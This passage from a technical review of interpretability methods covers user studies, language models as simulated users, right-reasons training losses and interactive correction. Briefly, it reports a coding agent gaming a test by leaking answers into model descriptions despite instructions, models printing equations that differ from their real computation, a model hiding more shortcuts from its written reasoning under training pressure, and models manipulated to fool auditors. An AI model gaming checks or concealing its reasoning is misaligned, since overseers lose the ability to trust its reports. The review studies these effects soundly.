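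The smaller studies had less variation. Lage and colleagues recommend running such studies with a model's eventual users, who are likely to be more patient and to know the task better. That advice is sensible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the two set-ups differed in more than expertise. The researchers all took every quiz, so a slow reader raised the times for every tree equally. Each crowd worker saw only one tree, because it would have been hard to call the same workers back for each new round. Much of the reduction in variation may come from testing the same people throughout, which could work with any group willing to return. The researchers also knew decision trees well but were not experts on mushrooms, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a doctor or a loan officer would read a tree.

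### What response times measure

Earlier experiments, whose design Lage and colleagues followed, provide part of the case for timing people. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), making a set of rules more complex clearly slowed people down but barely affected their accuracy. Each newly defined concept added about 8 seconds in one scenario and 5 in another. If nearly everyone eventually gets the answer right, researchers can tell an easy model from a hard one by response time but not by accuracy.

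Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested whether the same features make rules hard to use for different purposes. Participants read hand-written rules about which meals or medicines suit various aliens, a subject nobody knew anything about beforehand. They had to predict a recommendation, check one, or judge whether a change in the facts would affect it. In all three tasks and both scenarios, newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did. This supports forward simulation as a measure, since what makes prediction hard also makes the other two tasks hard. It is also in some tension with the idea that each dataset calls for its own kind of simplicity. The two results can both be true, because the aliens' rules varied one property at a time while learned trees differ in many ways at once, but the controlled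 experiment is the stronger evidence.

All three tasks make people read the explanation, but in ordinary work they may not bother. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested this with photographs of meals. In one experiment, participants predicted whether a simulated AI would judge that a meal exceeded a certain fat content. In another, participants made that judgement themselves with the AI's advice. The explanations either showed similar meals or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. People preferred and trusted the similar meals more when predicting the AI's answer, but the lists more when making the decision themselves. Those making the decision still noticed the AI's errors better with the similar meals.

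A preference formed while predicting a model's output may not hold in real use. Buçinca and colleagues compared preferences and trust across the two tasks, but not speed, so their result doesn't directly count against response times as a measure. But the apartment-price experiments support the same conclusion, because the people who could best simulate the model were no better at using it. Lage and colleagues chose forward simulation for cases where the model's purpose isn't yet settled, and they say any other task could replace it. For example, a hospital that wants doctors to catch a model's errors could score each model by how many errors the doctors catch.

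### Asking for judgements instead

Judgements are easier to collect than response times. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that asked people to calculate the outputs of mathematical formulas and describe how a formula behaves when part of it varies. The paper fits a simple model to the answers to estimate which properties make a formula hard, then uses that model to measure interpretability when searching for new formulas. The model is still a proxy for human measurements, and although it fits people better than a count of symbols does, it doesn't adapt to the person or the task.

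In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021), Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues went on to learn a separate interpretability measure for each user. While an evolutionary algorithm searches for accurate formulas, the user sees two at a time and clicks the one that seems more interpretable. A small neural network learns from the clicks and guides the search. It also chooses which formulas to show, based on where it is least certain. A run takes about ten minutes.

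Sixty-one engineering students tried the method on house prices and credit decisions. Virgolin and colleagues compared the formula rankings learned for different students, on a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 is the difference expected from random ordering. Two students' rankings differed by 0.13 on average, while a student's ranking differed from the survey-based measure by 0.20 and from a ranking by size by 0.25. A few pairs of students disagreed much more. So for most of this group, one shared measure would have worked nearly as well as personal ones.

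At the end, each student compared formulas from their own run with equally accurate ones from runs that had used the other two measures. For simple formulas, the measure made no difference. For more complex ones, students favoured those from their own run in three of four comparisons, by roughly 10 to 20 per cent, and favoured the formulas chosen for small size in the fourth, by about 7 per cent. Virgolin and colleagues call the preference "only marginal". They had not told the students what the variables meant, so the students could judge a formula only by its appearance. The students also chose formulas that seemed clear to them, which may not be the ones they could use.

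Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, ask people about meaning instead of simplicity. Hospital records contain around a thousand detailed codes, while a doctor thinks in broader concepts such as anxiety. In their method, a concept is a list of codes, and it applies to a patient whose record contains at least one of them. A logistic regression then makes its prediction from the concepts. The user starts each concept with a single code, and the algorithm extends the list:

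1. Find the 5 per cent of remaining codes that would most improve the predictions if they joined the concept.
2. Among these, propose the one the user is most likely to accept, judging by similar codes that the user has accepted or rejected.
3. Add the code only if the user accepts it.

A user might accept "generalised anxiety" as part of the anxiety concept but reject "other insomnia", even if including it would improve the predictions. Used as a prior, the user's judgement rules out every model that contains a rejected link.

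Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method on predicting whether restaurant reviews had good or bad ratings and whether doctors would prescribe a certain type of drug to patients with depression. The table shows how often each method applied the concepts correctly and how often its final prediction was right. Guessing would get half of the final predictions right.

| Method | Restaurants: concepts | Restaurants: prediction | Patients: concepts | Patients: prediction |
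|---|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts or rejects codes or words | 70.7% | 78.0% | 77.8% | 60.6% |
| User labels whole examples | 61.2% | 75.3% | 59.8% | 58.1% |
| User guides a topic model | 59.6% | 81.1% | 64.8% | 61.1% |
| Random forest, no concepts | – | 93.5% | – | 67.0% |

With ten proposals per concept, the method matched the intended concepts much better than the other two interactive methods. On the restaurant data, predictions based on the concepts were over 15 points less accurate than the random forest's.

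However, the test used a simulated user instead of people. The simulated user answered from Lage and Doshi-Velez's own lists of correct codes and never made a mistake. The researchers point out that real users might accept a link that seems right but makes the concept worse. The test shows that the algorithm makes good use of perfect answers, but it didn't measure how good a busy psychiatrist's answers would be.

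### Simulated users

A simulated user can also be used just to decide which explanations are worth testing on people. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) built one from a two-level decision tree. It learned each task from ten examples, because a person in a short study would see about that many. A second version used only the two most important features, to imitate people under time pressure.

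The explanations were attributions, which score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. Nofshin and colleagues varied whether the attributions were faithful to the model, sparse (with most scores at zero) or robust (changing little between similar inputs). The simulated users did best with different properties in different tasks:

- Faithful attributions helped most in judging whether the model had used a forbidden feature.
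- Robust ones helped most in predicting how a change to the input would affect the output.
- Faithful and sparse ones were equally good for forward simulation, but under time pressure sparse ones were better.

They then gave the same tasks to people, again with a story about aliens, and analysed the 156 participants who passed a comprehension check. The simulation predicted 17 differences between types of explanation. Seven of these appeared among all participants, and 13 appeared among the better-scoring half of each group. No significant result contradicted a prediction.

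The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Each group had about ten people, so the better-scoring half had about five. Selecting people by score also makes each group more uniform, which exaggerates the significance of differences. Nofshin and colleagues had also chosen many of the test questions because the simulated users showed the effect on them. Among all participants, none of the five predictions about time pressure held. The simulation still worked reasonably well as a filter, since none of the explanations it selected turned out to be significantly worse, but it couldn't replace the study with people.

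Such a simple simulated user has the advantage of visible assumptions. If people turn out to fixate on extreme values, as some participants did, a researcher can add that habit to the simulation. *CoAX* (2026) goes further by observing how people reason with attributions and then modelling their strategies. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) asked participants to think aloud while they used rules or weights to predict a model's output. Nofshin and colleagues warn that language models used as simulated users bring hidden assumptions, for example that people can remember and apply a complex explanation.

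### Language models as stand-ins

Researchers have nevertheless turned to language models, which can answer thousands of questions without training for each task. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated one user study with seven language models in place of people and reproduced most of its conclusions, though agreement varied between models. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models to compare concept-based explanations on a scale that would be impractical with people. It presents the results as an approximation that can motivate human studies.

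The broadest test so far is by Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. They adapted five published user studies and gave them to 14 models. For each study they compared the models' ranking of the explanations with the human ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average was 0.65:

| What the study measured | Average correlation |
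|---|---|
| Interest in a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Learning from explanations | 0.71 |
| Accuracy with an AI's advice | 0.67 |
| Improving a model by editing its data | 0.57 |
| Willingness to follow advice after a loan refusal | 0.51 |

The average correlation of 0.65 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because three of the five studies ranked only three conditions. With three conditions, swapping two neighbours gives 0.5, and a random order gives a positive correlation half of the time. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that the language model ranked the wrong condition first. Newer models weren't always better. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order exactly in the study of AI advice but scored −0.5 in the study of improving a model.

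Kenny and colleagues explain that a language model can get the score for every explanation wrong and still rank the explanations correctly, provided that its errors are similar. In the original study of learning, people scored 63.6 per cent with one type of explanation and 61.4 per cent with another. A language model that scored 5 points too high with both would preserve this order, but one that scored 5 points too high with the first and 8 with the second would reverse it. Rankings are therefore most reliable when the explanations are very different and people's results are far apart. They are less reliable in a search like the one by Lage and colleagues, which has to choose between hundreds of similar trees.

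Language models agree less closely with people when researchers look at individual answers or the size of effects. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions. A second language model acting as judge matched their yes-or-no predictions only about 60 per cent of the time. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tried to use language models to reproduce how often people rely on an AI's answers in five subject areas. The best model was off by 22.5 percentage points on the rates and by 8.3 points on the differences between subject areas. They calculated that repeating the study with new people would give an error of only about 3.5 points on those differences.

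In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a language model in the search where Lage and colleagues had used people. A coding agent writes new types of predictive model. A language model reads a printed description of each fitted model and answers questions about it, such as what it predicts for a given input. The interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and the agent keeps revising its code to improve both this score and the predictions.

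One of the resulting models passed 71 per cent of the tests that the agent had not seen, compared with 69 per cent for ordinary linear regression, and it predicted almost as well as the best black-box model. Some of the other models' descriptions contained the answers to the tests the agent had seen, and those models did much worse on new tests. Singh and colleagues had instructed the agent not to cheat in this way.

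Several of the models that passed print a simplified equation but make their predictions with a more precise calculation, so a reader can do well on the tests without seeing how the model really works. This problem could not arise in the experiments of Lage and colleagues, because participants saw the decision tree itself.

Singh and colleagues want models that AI agents can read, and say it is unclear how well their score reflects what people can read. The models improved agents' data analyses by 8 to 73 per cent on a benchmark. Even a perfect score would leave out how long people take to answer questions about a model, which Lage and colleagues measured. A language model can answer a question about a tree correctly, but its computing time is no guide to how long a person would need.

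## Training a model to have the right reasons

The rule "orange square means auklet" would do well on any proxy or response-time test but would still be wrong. To change what a model relies on, someone has to build their objection to the rule into its training.

An attribution prior is a training penalty that encodes what a model's attributions should look like. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, give the general form:

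minimise over θ: L(θ) + λ · Ω(Φ(θ, X))

θ stands for the model's weights and L for the ordinary training loss. Φ is the table of attributions for all the training examples X, Ω is a function that turns this table into a single number, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Like the L1 penalty, this penalty is equivalent to a prior, here proportional to exp(−λΩ). Unlike tree regularisation, which favours models that people can follow, an attribution prior favours models that rely on the right features, even if nobody can follow how the model combines those features.

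### The right-reasons loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed the first penalty of this kind. An annotator marks the features that should not matter, so that A_nd is 1 if feature d is irrelevant in example n and 0 otherwise. The loss is the sum of three terms:

- Right answers: −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ
- Right reasons: λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²
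- Weight decay: λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The right-answers term is the usual cross-entropy, where yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and ŷₙₖ is the model's probability for class k. The right-reasons term uses the input gradient, which measures how quickly the sum of the log probabilities over the classes changes with feature x_nd. Multiplying by A_nd removes the unmarked features, and squaring makes increases and decreases count equally. Weight decay keeps the weights small.

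The loss penalises large gradients on features marked irrelevant, but it does not reward large gradients on relevant ones. Ross and colleagues point out that even a relevant feature should often have a small gradient far from the decision boundary, and that nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. They penalise the gradients of marked features instead of deleting the features because people's marks can be imprecise.

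λ₁ is hard to set because researchers normally pick the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, which here usually contain the same confounder as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the right-answers and right-reasons terms are about equally large. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger λ₁ reduced accuracy to chance.

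### A model with duplicate features

A logistic regression shows what the penalty does. Suppose it has two features, the horn on the auklet's bill and the orange square, and each is 1 for auklets and −1 for other birds in the training data. The model computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts it into the probability that the bird is an auklet, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Because the two features are identical in training, only the sum of the weights affects the fit. If the best sum is 2, the model gives a training auklet a probability of 0.88. Weight decay then splits the sum evenly, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0².

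Now an annotator marks the square as irrelevant. With two classes, the gradient in the right-reasons term is

∂/∂x₂ [log p + log(1 − p)] = (1 − 2p) · w₂

This penalizes w₂ but not w₁. Shifting weight from the square to the horn doesn't change the fit, so with a strong penalty the weights approach 2 for the horn and 0 for the square, as intended.

The result is different if the photographs contain a third copy of the information that nobody has marked. Suppose that all the auklet photographs, and no others, also have dark corners. The table shows the probability that the model gives to a new auklet photograph in which the square, or both the square and the corners, look as they do for another species. The weights sum to 2 in every case.

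| Features | Marked | Horn | Square | Corners | p, square swapped | p, both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 1 | 1 | – | 0.50 | – |
| Two | Square | 2 | 0 | – | 0.88 | – |
| Three | None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Three | Square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the corners take half of the weight that the square has lost. An annotator who knows about the squares would test the model by swapping them, and the result would suggest that the problem is solved. Swapping the corners as well leaves the model undecided. The loss doesn't distinguish the horn from the corners, so somebody has to notice the corners and mark them too.

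The factor (1 − 2p) causes a separate problem. It is −0.8 at p = 0.9 but zero at p = 0.5, so a photograph on the decision boundary adds nothing to the penalty, although a slight change to its square could alter the label. This is harmless in a logistic regression, because w₂ is the same for every photograph and the penalty on confidently classified ones keeps it small. But a neural network can respond to the square in some photographs and not in others, so the penalty may fail to discourage this response in photographs where the model is unsure.

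Penalising the gradient of p itself would have the opposite weakness, because that gradient, p(1 − p) · w₂, is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks as the model becomes confident. Ross describes the gradients of log probabilities as more consistent within each class's region, and they worked best in practice.

### The decoy tests

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on data to which they had added confounders, which let them mark the confounder exactly and break its link with the label at test time. In Decoy MNIST, each picture of a handwritten digit has a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade corresponds to the digit in the training pictures, from 255 for a 0 down to 30 for a 9, but is random in the test pictures.

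A small network classified 96 per cent of ordinary test digits correctly, but only 55 per cent on the decoy version. When Ross and colleagues marked the squares and applied the penalty, accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits. They also added four measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumours. Without the penalty, accuracy was 92 per cent, but it fell to 81 per cent when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. With the penalty, removing the measurements made almost no difference to accuracy.

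A third dataset, made of tiny pictures, had two valid rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The network learned the corner rule every time. Penalising it for using the corner pixels made it learn the top-row rule instead. This required about 1,000 annotated pictures, or 5 per cent of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them.

These results show that the penalty can change a model's behaviour as well as its explanations, because accuracy on the altered test data doesn't depend on any explanation. However, the conditions were very favourable, because the researchers knew of every confounder and the model had no unmarked copy of one to use instead.

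For cases where nobody knows what to mark, they propose a search:

1. Train a model in the usual way.
2. Mark the features with the largest gradients in each example.
3. Train a new model with these features penalised, and add its largest gradients to the marks.
4. Stop when accuracy drops or the explanations no longer change, and let an expert choose among the models.

On Decoy MNIST, one round of this restored accuracy, although some later models used the squares again. The expert's task is the same as with a Rashomon set.

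### Where gradients fail

A gradient describes only what happens very close to a data point, so a network can satisfy the penalty and still depend on the marked feature. Suppose the square is either absent (s = 0) or present (s = 1), and a network computes

z = 4(3s² − 2s³) − 2

Then z is −2 without the square and 2 with it, so the square alone raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88. But the slope of z with respect to s is 24s(1 − s), which is zero at both s = 0 and s = 1, so the right-reasons penalty is exactly zero.

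Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, show that this is a general problem. In a theoretical analysis of a flexible class of models, they find that making a model flat at the training points ensures it is flat elsewhere only if the model is very smooth, and forcing it to be smooth can reduce accuracy. They instead search during training for the changes to the marked pixels that most harm the model's predictions, and train the model to give the right answer despite those changes.

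They compared the methods on a harder decoy test in which the decoy fills half of the picture and randomly swaps places with the digit:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst digit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1% | 10.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Damaging changes to marked pixels | 67.6% | 51.4% |
| Both | 96.9% | 95.8% |

Neither method is enough by itself here, partly because the decoy consists of hundreds of pixels that all carry the same information. Heo and colleagues work out a simple case in which D marked features each equal the correct answer, while the one relevant feature equals the answer plus noise with variance 1/K. Training with random changes to the marked features gives the relevant one a weight of K/(K + D). If K is 10, this weight is 0.91 with one marked feature but only 0.10 with 90. A squared penalty has the same weakness, because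 spreading a weight evenly over 90 features reduces the penalty to a ninetieth of what it would be on one. A model can therefore still rely on copied features even when the annotator has marked them all.

### Expected gradients and priors without marks

Erion and colleagues keep the idea of penalising attributions but replace the gradient with a better attribution, called expected gradients. For feature i of an input x, it is the average of

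(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′)

over reference examples x′ drawn at random from the data and values of α drawn at random between 0 and 1. In other words, the method moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the slope of the output f along the way, and multiplies it by how far the feature has moved.

On the curve above, the average slope from s = 0 to s = 1 is 4, so a photograph with a square gets an attribution of 4 relative to one without. Relative to another photograph with a square, it gets 0. If half of the data have squares, the attribution is 2, which equals the difference between the photograph's output, 2, and the average output, 0. The attributions always add up to this difference, a property Erion and colleagues call completeness. A network's use of the square therefore shows up in the attributions even if the curve is flat at the data points.

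The older method of integrated gradients uses a single reference, often a black image. With a black reference, black pixels always get zero attribution because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for them. Integrated gradients also needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per attribution, which makes training very slow. Expected gradients needs only one random reference and one random α per example at each training step, because the errors average out over many steps.

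With this attribution, Erion and colleagues wrote priors that don't require anyone to mark features. For images, they penalise the differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels:

Ω = Σ |φ_{i+1,j} − φ_{i,j}| + |φ_{i,j+1} − φ_{i,j}|

Under the smoothness prior, four pixels in a row with attributions 0, 1, 0 and 1 receive a penalty of 3, while 0, 0, 1 and 1 receive a penalty of 1. On CIFAR-10, this prior lowered accuracy from 93 to 85 per cent, but the model was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one on very noisy pictures. Accuracy fell this much partly because the researchers accepted any penalty strength that kept it within 10 per cent of the ordinary model's. With a limit of 1 per cent, the gain in robustness was modest.

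A similar prior, used in predicting how leukaemia patients respond to drugs, encourages the model to give similar attributions to genes that interact. It improved the predictions, but a version with randomly rearranged links between genes did not, so the biological knowledge itself seems to have helped. Applying the same prior to plain gradients didn't significantly improve on ordinary training. A third prior, which encourages the model to concentrate its attributions on a few features, gave better predictions of patients' survival from only 100 training cases.

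These priors need only a general belief about how a model should behave, which is much easier to supply than thousands of masks. But none of them would rule out a model that relies on the orange square, because attributions that pick out one small, evenly coloured square are both smooth and sparse.

### Explanatory interactive learning

With the dark corners, the difficulty was that the annotator had to know about them before training. A loop can relax this requirement by showing people explanations from the partly trained model. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, describe explanatory interactive learning as follows:

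1. Train a model on the examples annotated so far.
2. Select a new example.
3. Show a person the example, the model's prediction and an explanation of it.
4. Let the person correct the prediction, the explanation or both.
5. Add the correction to the training material, update the model, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

A model can make the right prediction for a bad reason, so it matters that people see its explanation too. Someone who sees only the label "auklet" on an auklet photograph will find no error to correct.

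The right-reasons loss turns a correction into a training penalty on gradients, and its variants penalise other attributions. One variant uses Grad-CAM, which works from a network's last convolutional layer and highlights the image regions that count most towards the predicted class. Another uses influence functions, which estimate how a small change to a training example would alter what the model learns. Influence functions require second derivatives, which makes training slow and hard to tune.

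Adding counterexamples needs no penalty. If a person marks the square as irrelevant, the program copies the photograph several times, changes the square in each copy and keeps the label "auklet". The square then stops predicting the label, so the ordinary loss discourages the model from using it. The HINT method instead rewards the model for relying on the region that the person considers right.

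Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods on decoy digits, decoy pictures of clothing and photographs of skin lesions, some of which contain a coloured patch. The figures are accuracies on test data:

| Method | Use of the correction | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| RRR | Penalty on gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
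| RRR-G | Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| RBR | Penalty on influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | Penalty on another attribution | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT | Reward for the right region | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| CE | Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary training, no decoys | None | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |

On the decoy data, the right-reasons loss (RRR) recovered all the lost accuracy, and influence functions and counterexamples recovered nearly all of it. RRR needed only a few dozen corrections, while counterexamples needed considerably more. HINT had no effect on the clothing data, probably because a model can rely on the right region and the decoy at the same time.

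CDEP's gains are suspicious because, on the digits, they owed little to the content of the correction. Accuracy improved by 18.2 points with correct masks and by 17.8 points with arbitrary ones.

No method improved accuracy on the skin lesions, but the explanations changed. Friedrich and colleagues measured how strongly an explanation highlights the confounder. With RRR-G, this score fell from 35.2 to 0.9 per cent for Grad-CAM, the explanation the method penalises. For LIME, which no method used in training, it fell only from 63.6 to 34.7 per cent. The researchers take the lower scores as proof that the method is useful even when accuracy doesn't rise. This claim is too strong, since a method trained to minimise an explanation's score can be expected to lower it.

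Average accuracy can stay flat while accuracy on particular groups changes a lot, so a flat average doesn't prove that a method failed. Heo and colleagues split a set of skin images into groups. About half of the harmless lesions had a patch beside them, so an ordinary network took the patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9 to 67.1 per cent, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6 to 63.2 per cent. The group average barely moved, but these changes would matter a great deal to a doctor.

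The skin images also gave the best example of why a loop helps. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the patches, the explanations highlighted dark corners in some images, a possible confounder the researchers had not known about. A person could mark those too in another round. However, the experiments didn't include such a round, and they used prepared masks instead of people's corrections.

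### The gender classification study

Biases in real data are rarely as simple as a grey square. Classifiers that label gender in photographs, for example, often rely on the surroundings. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) tested the methods on 1,830 everyday photographs of one person each, half of them labelled male and half female. They simulated a user who marks everything outside the person's outline as irrelevant.

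In each round, they corrected five photographs, chosen because the model's prediction was either uncertain or correct with high confidence. They made the corrections with counterexamples (a method called CAIPI), using one, three or five altered copies per photograph, with the right-reasons loss, or with both. The overlap score in the table measures how well the highlighted area matches the person's outline, where 1 is a perfect match.

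| Method | Overlap with the person | Highlighting on the background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.316 | 74% | 74.6% |
| Counterexamples, unsure cases, one copy | 0.343 | 70% | 75.4% |
| Counterexamples, confident cases, five copies | 0.502 | 58% | 66.1% |
| Right-reasons loss, best version | 0.356 | 64% | 72.4% |
| Both, confident cases, one copy | 0.463 | 54% | 74.9% |

The combination in the last row looks best because it shifted the highlighting towards the person without losing accuracy. Satriani and colleagues emphasise that counterexamples can improve accuracy, but the gain of 0.8 points amounts to about two photographs in a test set of 257.

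They also conclude that the methods can make the classifier fairer. Without correction, 53.8 per cent of its mistakes were on photographs of women, and with five counterexamples per confident case this fell to 52.0 per cent. But the total number of mistakes rose by a third, and the balance improved slightly because mistakes on men rose by a larger proportion than mistakes on women. Out of every 100 test photographs, the classifier got about 14 women and 12 men wrong before the correction, and about 18 women and 16 men afterwards.

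The simulated user counted everything inside the outline as relevant, including clothes, so Satriani and colleagues acknowledge that bias based on clothing is to be expected. Clothes play the same role here as the unmarked corners in the logistic regression, and a model that stops using the background can rely more on clothes. The study also has no test with changed backgrounds, unlike Decoy MNIST, where the shades change, so all the evidence that the model depends less on the background comes from explanations.

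### Teaching right reasons instead

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, object that penalizing a model for wrong reasons doesn't teach it the right ones. They argue that stating the right reason is much easier than listing every wrong one, since there may be endlessly many. They also think adding a penalty to the loss makes training worse, because the penalty and the cross-entropy can pull the weights in opposite directions and cancel out.

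Their remedy alternates between two stages. The network has layers that extract features from an image, layers that classify it, and an added mapping layer between them.

1. Update the whole network with the ordinary loss.
2. Black out everything except the region that contains the right reason, such as a bird's beak, and extract features from what remains. Then adjust only the mapping layer, so that the features of the full image become more like those of the masked one.

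Tao and Shokri investigated what the networks had learned by changing the test pictures instead of looking at attributions. They trained networks to tell cartoon foxes with triangular heads from cartoon cats with round ones, then tested them on the heads alone. With 50 balanced training pictures, their method was right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for a gradient penalty and 59 per cent for ordinary training. With 1,000, the figures were 92, 82 and 85 per cent. The advantage disappeared when only one in ten of those 1,000 pictures showed a fox.

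Networks trained with their method also agreed with each other more. On the same data with 50 pictures, two networks gave the same answer 93 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent after ordinary training. Tao and Shokri infer that the networks probably use the same reasons, but even if they do, the shared reason could be a bad one. In Ross and colleagues' experiment with two valid rules, ordinary networks agreed on the corner rule every time, and they would have agreed just as much if that rule had been a confounder.

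The logistic regression supports the objection, since its penalty moved weight to features nobody had marked. The claim that the right reason is easier to state is more doubtful. It holds for foxes and beaks, but Friedrich and colleagues think wrong reasons are usually easier to name. For a skin lesion, even a specialist might find it easier to rule out the patch than to outline everything that matters. Tao and Shokri also cite Friedrich and colleagues as evidence that penalties often fail to beat ordinary training. This is true for the skin lesions, but on the decoy clothing the right-reasons loss raised accuracy by 31 points.

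Teaching a model the right reason also doesn't stop it from using wrong ones, as HINT's failure on the clothing shows. Tao and Shokri concede that their method can't make a model use only the right reasons. It is sensible to combine feedback on right reasons with feedback on wrong ones, as Friedrich and colleagues also recommend.

### Explanations that change without the model

All the penalties on attributions rest on the inference, stated by Ross and colleagues, that if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, then correcting the explanations should correct the behaviour. The decoy tests support this inference, but in other experiments the explanation changes while the model's behaviour stays largely the same.

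In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a language model to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. They encouraged it to rely on the words that people consider important by adding a penalty on the attention weights in its top layer, which show how strongly the model draws on each word there.

Ferreira and colleagues then checked the result with DecompX, an attribution method that follows information through the whole network and was not used in training. The scores are the percentage chance that a word people consider important ranks above one they don't. The last column is an accuracy score (F1) on a different collection of film reviews.

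| Training | Top-layer attention | DecompX | Other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 58.5 | 91.0 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 58.4 | 93.1 |
| Strictly enforced penalty on attention across all layers | 63.2 | 76.9 | 89.6 |

The usual penalty transformed the explanation it acted on but left the DecompX attribution unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model had moved its use of other words to lower layers, where the penalty couldn't detect it. Without a second attribution, the model's slightly better score on other reviews would have looked like proof that relying on sensible words helps. When the researchers forced the model to rely on those words throughout, the score fell. They tested only one pretrained model and one task, but the result is a clear reason not to check a correction with the same explanation used to make it.

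Studies with images and other language tasks had similar results. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers to ignore everything outside a region marked by experts. The classifiers did better on data that differed from the training set, but not in proportion to how far their attributions had moved into the region. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) mentions an attempt to guide language models with readers' eye movements, which mostly brought no improvement.

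Someone who wants to mislead an auditor can change a model's explanations while barely changing its behaviour. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained image classifiers so that their explanations changed radically but their accuracy barely fell. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a model can be made to produce any chosen explanation without changing its predicted probabilities on any data point.

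The logistic regression shows how this is possible. Weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 5 and −3 for horn and square give identical predictions on all the data but very different attributions. Only a photograph with a swapped square can show whether a correction has changed the model's predictions.

Penalising a language model's written reasoning can go wrong in a similar way. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. In a small training run that put direct pressure on the reasoning, the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without that pressure.

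An attribution comes from applying a formula to the network, which does not change how the network runs. Written reasoning, however, is output that the model uses as input while working towards an answer. Penalizing it can therefore remove a useful warning and also change how the model solves the problem.

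## Correcting a model by editing its prototypes

Some models use prototypes to calculate their predictions, so deleting or replacing a prototype changes the model itself. Correcting a model's attributions, by contrast, may leave its predictions unchanged.

### Editing a clustering

An early version of this idea used clustering, without a neural network. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) sorts data into clusters and describes each one by a prototype, which is a real data point, and by the few features that matter most there. *iBCM* (Kim, Glassman and colleagues, 2015) lets users edit both. A user can make a different data point the prototype, or mark a feature as important or unimportant, and then states how confident they are in the change.

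If the user is very confident about a feature, the program treats the choice as fixed and rearranges the clusters to fit it. If the user is only somewhat confident, the program raises the prior probability that the feature matters, but the data can still outweigh this change. When the data do outweigh it, the program shows a message that describes the disagreement and invites the user to insist.

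Kim and colleagues had 24 people group simple shapes that differed in outline, pattern and sometimes colour, using datasets built so that several groupings fitted equally well. Participants said how they wanted to group the shapes, rated how well the program's grouping matched, edited it and rated the result. The ratings improved significantly in all eight conditions. The published test statistics, all about 6.1, can't be right, because they name a test whose statistic can't exceed 4.9 with 24 people. The finding is still plausible, since the program's first grouping could match a participant's wishes only by luck. It shows that the controls work, but not that people understood the data any better.

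Three teachers of introductory Python also used the program to group students' solutions for grading. They said it let them give feedback on more solutions than a fixed display did. But a single outlier in a cluster confused them, and they wanted to edit higher-level features, such as code structure, instead of keywords.

### From image to class

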